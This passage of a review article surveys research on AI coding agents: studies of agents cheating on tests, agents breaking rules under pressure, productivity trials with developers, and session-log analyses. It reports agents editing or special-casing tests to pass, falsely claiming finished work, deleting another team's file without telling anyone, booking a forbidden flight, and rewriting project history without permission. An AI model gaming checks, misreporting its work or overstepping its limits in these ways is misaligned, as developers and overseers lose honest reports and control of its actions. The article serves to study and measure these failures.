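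Explicitly banning cheating works better on some models than on others. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks with no rule, a short rule against cheating, or a detailed rule with a warning that cheating meant failure. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. Some of the remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test system.

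*When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* tested four models on coding tasks with various combinations of threats, difficulty and prohibitions. When the task was impossible, the models often gamed the tests even though the prompt forbade it. A rule against this is still worth writing down, but a team also needs a check that the agent can't influence.

### Tests that contradict the specification

On an ordinary benchmark, a passing test doesn't show how the agent passed it. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents on SWE-bench Verified that searched a project's saved history for information about its future code. Researchers usually have to read the run records, or have another model read them, to find such shortcuts.

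*ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this by making honest success impossible. It takes tasks from existing benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to reject 7. It tells agents to follow the specification, so any pass shows that the agent took a shortcut, such as editing the test or writing code that recognises the test and returns the result needed to pass.

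The researchers generated the contradictions with a language model, so some could have been faulty. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded a change if either the developers' original fix or an empty fix passed the altered tests.

The 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one version based on SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of the comparable short programming problems. These figures are not estimates of how often agents cheat in everyday work, because most everyday tasks can be solved honestly.

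On one set of short problems, the loosest prompt asked agents to follow the specification and pass all the tests, while the strictest told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest, but the older model o3 still cheated 33% of the time with the strictest. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. The reason for the smaller effect isn't clear, but those tasks involve many files and offer more ways to satisfy a test.

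Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests preserved honest performance and stopped them from passing by editing the tests, but they could still write code that treated the test cases specially.

Other models checking for cheating caught 86% to 89% of it on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the more realistic SWE-bench tasks. A reviewer of a large pull request may face the same difficulty.

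### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published a newer comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios and 20 models. The table's rates for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's news report on the tracker, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

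| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A team's choice of model can therefore matter a great deal. Some of the most capable models also had low cheating rates, which suggests that stronger agents don't inevitably cheat more, despite the correlation in AgentPressureBench.

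These rates aren't directly comparable with the older ones because the tracker's tasks aren't designed to be impossible, and its definition of cheating covers more than passing a test by a shortcut. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

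A low cheating rate on ordinary tasks also doesn't guarantee good behaviour when a user keeps rejecting results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. This is consistent with the tracker, since a model that cheats in 1% of runs will still cheat somewhere in a large evaluation.

The setting can sharply raise the rate of cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents using six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

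After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's shortcut, 34% of agents still cheated. This could matter on long projects, where a later agent may find a shortcut in the shared code or its history. A team that rejects a shortcut should probably also remove it from wherever the next agent will look for examples.

### When following the rules means failing

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* examines a different source of pressure, which Jiang and Ke Tang call "agentic pressure". It arises when an agent runs out of permitted options while the consequences of failure grow more serious. The agent may know the rule, but following it would mean giving up on the goal.

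In one travel-planning case, the agent had to get someone to Tokyo by 9:00 without using a plane. It searched for trains and found that the fastest would arrive five hours late. After several more attempts, it booked a flight and called this an exception justified by the urgency. When the same deadlock was presented without urgent wording, the agent refused and explained that no permitted route existed.

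Jiang and Tang tested five models on travel planning, web tasks, the use of software tools and medical scenarios. They counted a goal as achieved even if the agent broke a rule to reach it. Under high pressure, GPT-4o followed 54.5% of the applicable rules, down from 71.1%, while its success rate rose from 60.9% to 69.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance fell further, from 69.2% to 46.8%, but its success rate also fell, so breaking rules didn't always help the agent reach its goal.

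Neither repeating the safety rules prominently nor asking the agent to criticise its own plan prevented the decline. Keeping urgent messages and failed attempts away from the planning part of the system worked somewhat better, raising compliance under pressure to 55.8% for Gemini and 56.1% for GPT-4o.

The experiment doesn't isolate agentic pressure as cleanly as the definition suggests. The high-pressure scenarios put the goal in direct conflict with the rules, which made the rules harder to follow, and also used urgent wording. The models are old, and none of the tasks involved software development. A comparable coding case might be an agent that must run a three-hour test suite before a release in one hour. The study didn't test whether an agent in that situation would skip the tests or report the conflict.

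Some models do report such conflicts when they have the option. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) tests models on 1,200 business scenarios in which a company rule conflicts with a business goal. In one, a large customer will cancel unless the firm breaks its policy against custom features. The model can follow the rule, make an exception or pass the decision to a superior.

GPT-5 escalated the decision in 31.3% of cases without added pressure, and in 54.0% to 72.0% with pressure such as a threat of bad publicity or private encouragement from an executive. Gemma 3 and Qwen-3, by contrast, usually made an exception even without added pressure. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the researchers deliberately wrote rules that didn't fit every situation.

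The two studies used different models and tasks, but the option to ask someone probably explains part of the contrast. In *GAIN*, escalation is one of three answers the model can choose, and it carries no penalty. Each scenario is a single question in Japanese, so the results don't show what a model would do after hours of failed attempts. A coding agent working overnight may have nobody to ask, and it may have been told that stopping counts as failure.

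The strictest prompt in *ImpossibleBench* also gave agents an acceptable way to stop, and it led to much less cheating on short problems. A team could likewise tell an agent to leave a pull request unfinished, with a note about the conflict, if it can't meet a requirement honestly.

### Deadline wording in coding prompts

None of these experiments isolates how urgent wording affects code. Deaconu and colleagues linked such wording to worse code from open-weight models, and one blogger tested it on Claude in two small experiments.

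*Claude Code in a Crunch* (subaud, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which Claude Code wrote a link shortener, a program that reads tables from text, and a rate limiter, which restricts how often someone can use a service. One prompt said the work was urgent, with a customer demonstration the next morning. The other told the agent to take its time and "build it well". Claude Code wrote each program twice under each prompt, producing six urgent and six unhurried versions. An AI reviewer compared the two sets without knowing which was which.

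The reviewer found that all six urgent versions had correctness bugs that were absent from the unhurried ones. The bugs differed between runs. In one case the agent left out part of the table specification but reported that it had implemented all the requirements.

The urgent wording didn't reliably make the agent faster. In the first run, the urgent versions took the same time or less, but in the second they all took longer. Adding four rules to the urgent prompt, such as never dropping features or skipping tests, raised the reviewer's rating of the link shortener from 5.5 out of 10 to 7.75 in one run and 8.75 in the other.

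The follow-up, *Trying to Trick Claude About Urgency*, was larger, and its findings were less consistent. It compared six wordings, with about eight to ten Sonnet runs per wording on each task and four Opus runs on the table reader. An AI reviewer scored the anonymous results side by side from 1 to 10.

| Wording | Table reader, Sonnet | Table reader, Opus | Link shortener, Sonnet | Rate limiter, Sonnet |
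|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take your time, build it well | 7.60 | 8.25 | 7.39 | 7.75 |
| Urgent, demo tomorrow | 6.67 | 7.31 | 7.42 | 8.22 |
| Old, low-priority ticket | 7.22 | 7.56 | 7.31 | 7.72 |
| Exploratory work, no users | 7.33 | 7.56 | 8.28 | 8.15 |
| For a blog post | 7.12 | 7.69 | 8.06 | 7.88 |
| No deadline, take days | 7.78 | 7.94 | 8.25 | 8.28 |

Urgency lowered the score on the table reader by almost a point for both models. It made no real difference on the link shortener, and on the rate limiter the urgent versions scored higher than the "take your time" versions. The blogger suggests that urgency made the agent skip needless complexity on the rate limiter. Averaged over the three tasks, urgency lowered Sonnet's score by only 0.15 points.

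The post concludes that wording to reduce urgency helped Sonnet and hurt Opus, but its table supports a narrower claim. Averaged over all three tasks, three of the four remedies beat the "take your time" prompt for Sonnet. Opus attempted only the table reader task. On that task, all four remedies beat the urgent wording for both models, but only one beat "take your time" for Sonnet and none did for Opus.

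Adding an urgent request to the exploratory wording lowered the score on the table reader to 6.81, close to the 6.62 for urgency alone in the same batch. This suggests reassuring context may not offset an urgent line in the same prompt, but the result is tentative because there were only four runs of each.

The "take your time" prompt also asks for good work, so it isn't a neutral baseline. Neither experiment included a prompt with the task alone. The closest was the blog-post wording, which mentions neither time nor quality. On the table reader, both models' scores with that wording were roughly midway between their scores with "take your time" and with the urgent wording, so urgency may have lowered scores and the request for quality may have raised them. The posts report no confidence intervals, the reviewer was an AI model, and each program took minutes to write, so the experiments can't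 show how urgent wording affects a five-week project.

The blogger recommends keeping deadlines out of prompts. That seems sensible when the date wouldn't change the work, since the urgent line didn't consistently save time. But if the agent has to choose what to leave out, it needs to know the constraint. The manager of the billing project could have written that credit notes in dollars must be ready by Friday and that euros and pounds could wait, which would have given the agent an honest way to meet the date.

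### Why agents take shortcuts

One explanation is that developers often train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. On programming tasks, they may use an automatic test to judge the results, so training also rewards shortcuts that pass the test. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* suggests that a lot of such training might lead a model to act as if every prompt told it to win at all costs.

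This would explain why agents cheat when nobody is rushing them, as in Vaid's first rounds. It resembles Austin's model of shortcuts, except that the agent doesn't need to worry about a career. The explanation also fits the large differences between companies' models, since companies can detect and penalise shortcuts during training. But none of these experiments varied the training, so other differences between the models could be responsible.

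Training models to pass tests less easily explains the table readers written under urgent prompts, because the blogger gave the agent no hidden score to game. Models may instead be imitating people. They learn from text in which a message about a demonstration tomorrow often comes before quick, rough work, so an urgent prompt could make rough code more likely. If so, the agent could write hurried-looking code without finishing any sooner, which is roughly what happened.

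Imitation can't fully explain the results either. In *GAIN*, people made exceptions about twice as often when they stood to gain personally (20.1% against 10.9%). Leading models almost never did, probably because later training discourages self-serving behaviour. It is also hard to explain the better result for the urgent rate limiter by imitation alone, unless hurried people write simpler code that sometimes works better.

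A more charitable explanation is that the agent is making a fair guess about what the user wants. A user who shows interest only in the public score and asks for "a clear score jump" may appear to want exactly that. Likewise, a developer who asks an agent to pass all the tests may appear to want that even when one of the tests is wrong. The sharp drop in shortcuts after an explicit ban supports this explanation, because it shows that the agents could work differently once they knew what the user wanted.

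GPT-5 cheated on more than half of one set of impossible SWE-bench tasks even after researchers told it to stop and report bad tests. In *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, agents often acknowledged that they were taking a dishonest route, so those agents hadn't simply misunderstood the request.

An experiment could help separate these explanations by independently varying the urgency, the visible score and the explicit rules on the same coding tasks. If urgency lowered quality even when there was no score to game, imitation would be a more likely explanation. If the agent kept taking shortcuts that it recognised as forbidden, misunderstanding would be unlikely to explain them.

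## Developers studied at work with AI

A developer can supply a missing requirement or reject a bad change, but doing so takes time. Most of the benchmarks and experiments so far left the developer out or used a program instead. Researchers who study real developers have mostly either timed their work with and without AI or collected records of their ordinary sessions.

### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

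*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers, who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real bugs and features they intended to work on, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they could still work without it.

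The trial measured the effect of AI as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The raw averages showed a 34% slowdown with AI, but the tasks that allowed AI were slightly harder, judging by forecasts the developers had made before the coin flips. After adjusting for those forecasts, the researchers found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

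The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had cut it by 20%, although the measured result was a slowdown. On those figures, a developer who spent 12 hours on a job with AI would think it had saved 3 hours, while the measured slowdown implies that the job would have taken about 10 hours without AI. The developers' misjudgment is better established than the slowdown itself, because even the most favourable end of the interval is a small slowdown, far from a 20% saving.

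Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

Unstated knowledge probably contributed to the slowdown. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew well, and they reported that the AI didn't use important context they had in their heads. The accountant's rounding rule in the billing example is this kind of knowledge. A developer who knows such a rule may take longer to explain it than to write the code. Becker and colleagues treat this explanation as speculative because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

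The result is now mainly of historical interest, since agents have improved a great deal and fewer than half the participants had used Cursor before. The trial also didn't measure problems that build up over weeks, because developers had to split any task they expected to take more than two hours.

### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither group was clearly faster with AI. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by then, but says the data can't reliably show by how much.

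The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Leaving out a few such jobs can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has eight jobs that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI halves the total time, from 36 hours to 18. If the developer leaves out the long job, the trial shows no effect.

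METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to accept the coin flip. Agents made time harder to record, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Some developers said they had chosen different tasks, or finished them to a different standard, when they could use AI.

If people choose different work when they have an agent, time saved per task no longer measures the benefit. Someone might use an agent to build a dashboard ten times faster, but they would never have bothered to build it by hand. METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and about the value of the work to respondents, their team or its leadership in a May 2026 survey. The survey relies on self-reports, and the first trial showed how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work.

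### One task for everyone

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot whose design avoids some of these problems. Everyone did the same task, making a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing AI model further) run faster. The researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, so nobody had to work without AI.

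Each participant had eight hours of active work. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

That figure compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster a team would be with AI than without. It also depends on how quickly the gains diminish. For instance, if people using Opus 4.6 had barely improved after their fifth hour, measuring them at the eighth would exaggerate their disadvantage.

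In the fixed task, participants can also tell whether a script got faster by timing it, without knowing years of a project's history. Needing that knowledge seems to have been the main difficulty in the first trial. The pilot is good evidence that a better model can help people with such work, but weak evidence about whether it helps on a mature project with unwritten rules.

### Code that someone else has to extend

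METR's trials timed only the original work. A tool that saves time at first could still take more of a team's time overall if the resulting code is harder to change. The experiments on inherited code tested only how agents, not people, worked with it.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-phase experiment on extending code written with and without AI. In the first phase, 76 participants added a feature to RecipeFinder, a Java web application, either with AI or without it. In the second, 75 new participants each extended one of those solutions, assigned at random, without AI help. About 95% of all participants were professional developers.

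People in the second group who inherited AI-assisted code did not differ significantly from those who inherited code written without AI in how long they took, the quality of the code they produced, how much of it their tests covered or how productive they felt. A further analysis suggested better code quality when the original developer used AI habitually, but any benefit was small and uncertain.

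The researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. They had aimed for 256 completed tasks across the two phases but got 151. With 75 people in the second phase, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary), but only a 17% chance of detecting a difference of one-fifth. Many participants also took long breaks, so the researchers often had to rely on participants' estimates of how long they had worked.

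Every solution also had to pass acceptance tests, so nobody in the second phase inherited plainly broken code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* similarly found no measurable disadvantage when agents built on their own working code. Together, these results make it less likely that AI-assisted code is always much harder to extend, but neither study covered the kind of faulty code that caused most of the problems in the agent experiments.

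The experiment ran in late 2024, when participants mostly used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor for suggestions and conversation, and none gave the whole task to an autonomous agent. Developers have since begun to accept much more code at a time. Adding a single feature also leaves little room for code bloat to accumulate.

The design also couldn't detect a loss of understanding by the original developer, because everyone in the second phase was new to the code. On a real project, the person who extends a feature often built it, and they may remember much less about it if an agent wrote the code. Borg and colleagues name this as a risk for future studies to examine.

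In the first phase, people who used AI had a median completion time 30.7% shorter than those who didn't. The researchers had chosen the AI group partly by who preferred working with AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the second phase, which was randomised.

### How much agent code people keep

Trials change how people work, at least by telling them when they may use AI, and session logs avoid this problem. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had installed a tool that records their conversations with coding agents. The tool links each session to the resulting commits and records which lines the agent wrote. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

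In a quarter of sessions, the agent wrote none of the committed code and instead helped with tasks such as explaining code or debugging. In 41%, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which the researchers call vibe coding. Vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over half in recent months.

| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Agent's code that reached a commit | Median cost per 100 committed lines | New security warnings per 1,000 lines |
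|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person | 25.0% | n/a | $1.33 | 0.12 |
| Person and agent | 33.9% | 55.9% | $0.92 | 0.15 |
| Almost entirely the agent | 41.1% | 65.0% | $2.71 | 0.47 |

Overall, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit. People decided not to commit another 30% or so of the code, and agents rewrote a smaller part themselves, often after a complaint.

Discarded code can still help a developer decide what to build. People kept more of the agent's code when they wrote almost none themselves, but that higher survival rate could mean either that the code was better or that they checked it less.

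An automatic scanner raised nearly four times as many new security warnings per line for code from vibe-coding sessions as for code that people wrote themselves. This gives some reason to worry about whether people check the agents' code carefully enough. But people choose when to hand all the coding to an agent, and they may do so more often on experimental projects or in parts of a program where such warnings are common, so the comparison can't show that the agents caused the whole difference.

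These rates may soon change. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which draws on the same data, reports that the share of surviving code was only 44% in an earlier release. Better agents, different users or changes in measurement could explain the increase.

### How often people interrupt and correct

In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one request and the agent's response to it. In another 45.7%, they corrected the response, rejected it or reported that something didn't work. Both rates were similar whether the agent wrote all of the code or none.

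Users changing their minds explains little of this. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to sort sessions by the user's behaviour, and users who changed their goals partway through accounted for no more than about 8% of sessions. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who knows what they want and keeps correcting the details.

Sessions can go well even when developers correct the agent often. Language models rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. Human raters gave similar ratings on a sample of 100 sessions. Many sessions probably succeeded because of the corrections, which single-task benchmarks don't allow.

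The ratings may overstate the agents' performance, because people could have abandoned or never recorded their worst sessions. The average score was 73.2, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions had failed completely and gone unrecorded, the true average would be 58.6.

Agents rarely gave people a chance to correct a plan before acting on it. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Asking more often would also have a drawback, because answering ten questions about a small fix could take a developer as much effort as writing it. But in week three, the billing team could have answered a question about rounding in a minute.

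### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. This suggests that people don't simply supervise an agent less as they come to trust it.

Experienced users were also more willing to let the agent act without asking. New users turned on automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced in more than 40%. Users who approve every command have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad command before it runs, but when they let the agent run on its own they have to watch for trouble and interrupt when they see it.

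Anthropic interprets this as a shift in how people supervise. That seems reasonable, but experienced users may also give the agent longer and harder jobs, with more opportunities to interrupt. People who had a poor experience may have stopped using the tool, so those with hundreds of sessions aren't a random sample of those who started.

Developers have many fewer routine approvals to give when they let the agent run. This works best when a mistake is easy to see, such as a command that names the wrong folder.

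### What goes wrong between developer and agent

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines why developers correct coding agents. A language model read 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories and identified each breakdown that led a developer to object. The sessions came from an early part of SWE-chat and a larger set of conversations that developers had published through another tool. A second pass discarded reported breakdowns that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of these to be genuine.

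| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread the request | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Said an upload had succeeded when it hadn't |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Broke a feature that used to work |
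| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.6% | Blamed a cache for a fault in one file |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Took a question as permission to edit the code |
| Ran commands incorrectly | 2.9% | Used the wrong file path |

An episode can belong to more than one row. The figures are shares of the problems that developers complained about, so they don't show how often an agent breaks instructions. They also overrepresent problems that developers would mention in the chat, since a developer who spots a small bug may fix it without commenting.

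In 44% of the misread requests, the developer had left out something important and the agent filled the gap with a plausible guess. Tang and colleagues attribute 41% of the wrong diagnoses to the agent acting before it had looked at enough of the project. Asking an agent to state its interpretation and plan before it edits anything should help with both problems, although the study didn't test this.

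The researchers attributed only 4.3% of episodes to lost context, such as when the agent returned to a design that the developer had already replaced. In 36.5%, the agent failed to follow an instruction that it had clearly received.

This is some evidence against blaming most broken instructions on a full context window, but the causes are uncertain. The model that assigned the causes matched human experts' judgments only 72% of the time, and it couldn't determine a cause in more than a quarter of episodes. It also read each session separately, so it would probably not count a rule as forgotten if someone gave it in week one and the agent broke it in a new session in week three.

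### False reports in ordinary sessions

In a typical false report, the agent said something was finished and the developer replied that it still didn't work. In more than a quarter of the false reports, the agent had also broken an explicit condition, for instance by reporting a requirement as satisfied when a required file was missing.

By this count, agents made about 3,600 false reports, or roughly 18 for every 100 sessions, though a single session can contain several. A separate analysis by the AI research organisation Transluce, which Baumann and colleagues cite, found that agents oversold their success in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The figures probably differ because Tang and colleagues counted any wrong statement about the work that a developer corrected, even if the agent had made an honest mistake.

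Both figures are far below the 52% that Zeng and colleagues found. But that 52% is a share of failed steps only, and hidden tests exposed faults that a developer might not have noticed for weeks. Tang and colleagues' data would not include the agent's claim in the billing example that it had tested all three currencies, because nobody challenged that claim.

False reports and broken instructions each made up a growing share of all breakdowns between February 2025 and April 2026. The number of breakdowns per user message fell over the same period, so false reports didn't necessarily become more common. Agents may have improved faster at writing code than at describing what they had done.

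### Who notices and who repairs

Most breakdowns took up developers' time and reduced their trust. Only 8.5% of episodes caused visible damage to the code, the project or another system, and only 11 of the 16,118 were hard to reverse. In some of those 11, an agent finalised a release without permission, or rewrote a project's saved history and deleted work that nobody had committed.

Among damaging episodes, 31% of those involving command-line agents affected the wider project, for instance through a commit to the wrong branch, compared with 13% of those involving agents built into a code editor. Command-line agents often have broader jobs, including deploying software, so the difference doesn't mean that the same agent would be safer in an editor.

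When the log showed how a problem was resolved, the agent had fixed it after the developer complained in 91% of cases and on its own in 3%. The 3% figure is weak evidence of how often agents correct themselves, because the study counted a problem only if the developer objected. If an agent noticed a failing test and fixed it before replying, the study would not have counted it.

Logs also don't record damage that appears after the conversation ends, like the missing invoices in the billing example. The low rate of serious damage therefore includes only damage that developers noticed during a session.

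### From one session to the next

Long projects take many sessions, and breakdowns often occur in consecutive ones. In Tang and colleagues' data, a session had a 52% chance of a breakdown if the previous session had one, compared with 34% otherwise. Faulty code and incorrect commands were especially likely to recur.

The cause may stay in the project, for example as a missing instruction or a bug that the agent didn't really fix. Alternatively, some projects may be harder, or some developers may complain more, which would produce the same pattern even if nothing carried over. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare sessions within the same project before and after someone removed the suspected cause.

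Large datasets don't necessarily provide that kind of history. A later Anthropic study of Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, which is fewer than two sessions per person on average. SWE-chat has more sessions per repository, but its main results are about turns and sessions, so they don't show how one developer and one agent work together over a month.

None of these studies measured the effect of a deadline either. METR paid its developers by the hour, which gave them no financial reason to hurry, and Borg and colleagues let people spread their task over several sittings. The session studies classified what users asked for and how they reacted, but didn't record whether a release was due.

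SWE-chat could help fill this gap because it links conversations to dated commits. Researchers could choose projects with regular releases, as Edbert and colleagues did, and compare the last week before each release with other weeks. They would need to measure later bugs as well as corrections, because developers in a hurry may check less, and a drop in corrections just before a release could mean that developers were missing more bugs.

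## Records from repositories and companies

Unlike session logs, records from companies and public repositories show what happens to a change after the conversation ends, such as how long it waits for review, whether anyone merges it and whether someone later has to repair it. These records cover months of ordinary work by whole teams. But nobody assigned the agents at random, so researchers have to work out which differences in outcomes are due to agents.

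### Comparing early adopters with late ones

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that use Jellyfish, an analytics platform for engineering teams. Their data covers about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, tasks and calendar entries.

They used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group that adopts a tool with the change over the same period in a group that does not. "Staggered" means that adopters start at different times. Suppose one firm starts using agents in March and another in September. By June, the average review time has risen from 20 hours to 26 at the first firm and from 18 to 20 at the second. The second firm had no agents yet, so its two-hour increase must have another cause, which probably affected the first firm too. Subtracting those two hours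 from the first firm's six leaves four hours as the estimated effect of agents.

The estimate is right only if reviews at both firms would have slowed equally without agents. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because adoption dates depend partly on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot tests take, which should depend little on how fast a firm is growing. The assumption would be wrong if firms tended to buy agents just as they took on more ambitious projects, because harder projects could also slow reviews.

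After adopting agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code, 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. Earlier AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, had effects of 5% to 12%, and only the increase in commits was statistically significant.

Firms didn't clearly finish more work. Chen and Stratton counted resolved tasks in the tracking program Jira and completed "epics", which are whole features or projects. Neither count rose significantly, and the estimates for agents rule out a gain of more than 12%. The counts could have missed a gain if tasks had grown larger, but the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how long each task would take and found no change.

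Code review seems to be one reason output stayed flat. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. In a post about an earlier version of the paper, Jellyfish suggests other reasons, such as engineers using the time they save for testing, or firms giving agents mostly low-priority work. Either could explain the flat output, but not the slower reviews.

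In *Code review bottlenecks*, Wang (2026) describes the same problem at Assembled, the software company where he is chief technology officer. After engineers adopted agents, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16. Engineers opened more pull requests but merged only slightly more. These are one company's own figures, with no comparison group.

### From lines of code to releases

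*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, through three generations of AI tools. These are autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which work under the developer's supervision; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and then submit a pull request.

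The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. They avoided comparisons within the same year because many apparent non-adopters may have been using AI privately. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
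| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Interactive agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +34% | +72% | +14% | n/a |

The row for autonomous agents counts only what the agents produced, and agents can't publish releases. Demirer and colleagues add up the rows to get a cumulative gain of about 180% in commits but only 30% in releases. Those sums combine developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with a different group who adopted agents in 2025.

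People often adopt a tool just before a busy period, which could make any tool look effective. To check for this, the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a 23% increase. The effect of interactive agents was far larger, so busy periods probably don't explain most of it.

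The percentages are averages of each developer's own change, so going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. For interactive agents, commits rose 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active quarter. A firm of busy professional developers should therefore expect smaller gains than these averages.

The effect on releases is less certain than the effect on code. When the researchers analysed the interactive tools separately, the effect on releases was 29% for Claude Code but close to zero for the other two. Counting releases could also miss a real gain if each release contained more.

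App stores show a similar pattern. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time than before to try new apps.

### Why ten times the AI input adds so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. For example, someone must review code before it becomes part of the product. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is zero, the scarcer input limits output, just as a factory with a thousand left shoes and ten right ones can make only ten pairs. The higher σ is, the better a surplus of one input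 can make up for a shortage of the other.

If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight on the earlier stage's output. The researchers estimate σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

For example, if AI and human effort have equal weights (θ = 0.5), multiplying the AI input by ten multiplies output by (0.5 × 10⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.26, a gain of 26%. Doubling the AI input would raise output by 21%, and unlimited AI input would still raise it by only about 26%, because human effort hasn't grown. If the team with ten times the AI input also doubled its human effort, its output would almost double again, to about 2.5 times the original level.

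The researchers' best fit gives the earlier stage a weight of 0.75, which raises the maximum gain at each stage to 59%. Their model has five stages after coding, and the gain shrinks at each one. Given autocomplete's 228% gain in lines of code, the formula predicts 54% more files changed and 9% more releases, close to the measured 51% and 10%.

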